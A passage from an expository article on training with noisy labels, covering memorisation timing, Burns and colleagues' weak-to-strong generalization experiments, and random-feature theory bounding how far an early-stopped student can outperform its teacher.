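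By step 4,000, the models gave the correct answer to nearly 100% of the sums that had wrong answers in the training data, although they had never seen the correct ones. Later they memorised the wrong answers, and by the end they reproduced almost every training answer, right or wrong, while remaining almost perfectly accurate on new sums. Stopping early would therefore have kept the models from memorising the errors, but would hardly have improved their accuracy on new sums.

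This order is the opposite of that in Liu and Lu's modular addition, where networks fitted the corrupted labels slightly earlier. The way the numbers are written may explain part of the difference. Liu and Lu's one-hot code gives every number its own input, whereas written-out sums share digits and all follow the same rule for adding them.

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes two earlier studies of fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on a particular task. Tänzer and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to find names in text using noisy labels. They distinguished a fitting phase, a phase in which performance settled, and a later memorisation phase. Kim and colleagues found that methods that train only a small number of weights are generally more robust at noise rates of 20% to 60%, and attributed this to the methods' limited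 capacity to memorise.

### Training on a weaker model's labels

A weaker model's labelling mistakes can be very regular. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used weaker models as labellers to imitate a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small language model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. The largest model they fine-tuned was GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable. They tested this method on 22 language benchmarks, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

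They measured success as the share of a performance gap that the student recovers:

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)/(accuracy of the same student trained on correct labels − supervisor's accuracy).

A student that copies its supervisor recovers 0% of the performance gap, and one that does as well as if it had learned from correct labels recovers 100%. On the language benchmarks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half when its supervisor was a GPT-2-level model. On the preference task, students usually recovered only about 10%.

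When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy against the true labels often rose and then fell before it had seen the whole training set once. The student was learning which mistakes the supervisor makes, and those predictions carried over to new examples. It cannot have been memorising labels from repeated examples, because it had seen each example at most once.

Burns and colleagues estimated the harm from training too long by stopping at the step with the best accuracy on true test labels, which no one could do in practice. This recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end did on the preference task, and 15 more on the language benchmarks. Stopping when accuracy on weak labels peaked was 10 points worse on the benchmarks than stopping with true labels, so it achieved only about a third of the possible gain. Weak validation labels contain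 the same mistakes the student is learning, which made a substantial difference here but not on CIFAR-10N. The best true accuracy may be slightly overstated, because it is the maximum of a noisy measurement.

Larger students agreed less often with their supervisor's mistakes, even without early stopping. So a student with enough capacity to copy the mistakes does not necessarily copy them, at least when fine-tuning data is limited. Burns and colleagues also added a loss term that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions when they contradict the weak labels, much as early-learning regularisation does. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this term raised the typical share of the gap recovered on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also made the choice of stopping time less important.

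### How far a student can beat its teacher

The explanation does not require a pretrained language model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies teachers and students with one hidden layer of fixed random weights, so training changes only the output weights. The teacher has few hidden units and learns from the true target function. The student has many more but learns only from the teacher's outputs. Training uses squared loss and unlimited data, so the student cannot overfit to individual examples.

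Because the hidden weights are fixed, the student has fast and slow directions that never change. In this setting they are functions of the input rather than patterns over a finite training set. If the teacher's function has a component bᵢ in a direction with eigenvalue λᵢ, a very wide student that starts from zero has learned

(1 − exp(−λᵢt)) bᵢ

by time t. At convergence it reproduces the teacher exactly and gains nothing. It can beat the teacher only if training stops earlier, or if something else limits how closely it fits the slow directions.

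Early stopping helps if the target lies in fast directions and the teacher's mistakes lie mostly in slow ones. Suppose the target is a fast pattern of length 1, with eigenvalue 1, but the teacher's single unit mixes it with a slow pattern, with eigenvalue 0.01. The best the teacher can do might be 0.9 of the fast pattern and 0.3 of the slow one, which gives a squared error of 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10. A student trained on this teacher's outputs learns:

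| Time | Fast pattern (target 1) | Slow pattern (target 0) | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.186 |
| 7.5 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.046 |
| 500 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.099 |
| Convergence | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.100 |

At its best, the student's error is about a ninth of the teacher's. The student avoids most of the teacher's mistake in the slow direction, but it cannot make up the missing 0.1 in the fast one, because its training labels only reach 0.9 there. The remaining error is close to 0.01, the square of the teacher's error. Medvedev and colleagues proved that gains of this quadratic size occur in their model.

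They also proved that the student cannot do much better. If the target has length 1 and the teacher's squared error is L, the student's error is at least ¾L² at every stopping time. A teacher with an error of 0.1 therefore cannot produce a student with an error below 0.0075.

Geometry gives the reason. At every time, the student's function is the teacher's with each component multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1. All such functions lie inside a ball whose diameter runs from zero to the teacher's function. The teacher is the best fit its units allow, so its squared length is 1 − L. The ball's radius is then ½√(1 − L), and its centre is ½√(1 + 3L) away from the target. Even the closest point in the ball has a squared error of

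¼(√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))²,

which is never less than ¾L².

The limit assumes that the student starts from zero. A pretrained student may already contain part of the target that its teacher lacks, so the limit does not apply to the experiments of Burns and colleagues.

It also concerns squared error, which can be large even when a classifier makes few mistakes. If the teacher in the example had an error of 0.99, it would contain only 0.01 of the fast pattern. A student that learned only this part would still have a squared error of 0.98, but its output would have the correct sign everywhere. Wu and Sahai analysed classification in a different linear model and proved that a student can succeed even when its teacher's labels are barely better than random guesses.

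A ridge penalty, like early stopping, can keep a student from copying its teacher's mistakes. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression* studies similar models with this penalty and proves that the student's error can fall at a faster rate than the teacher's as the models and datasets grow. *From Linear to Nonlinear* extends the theory to a student that learns features, using a linear convolutional teacher and a convolutional student with ReLU units. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives error bounds for classification more generally, which depend on the quality of the weak model, and recommends against training the strong model for too long on the weak model's labels.
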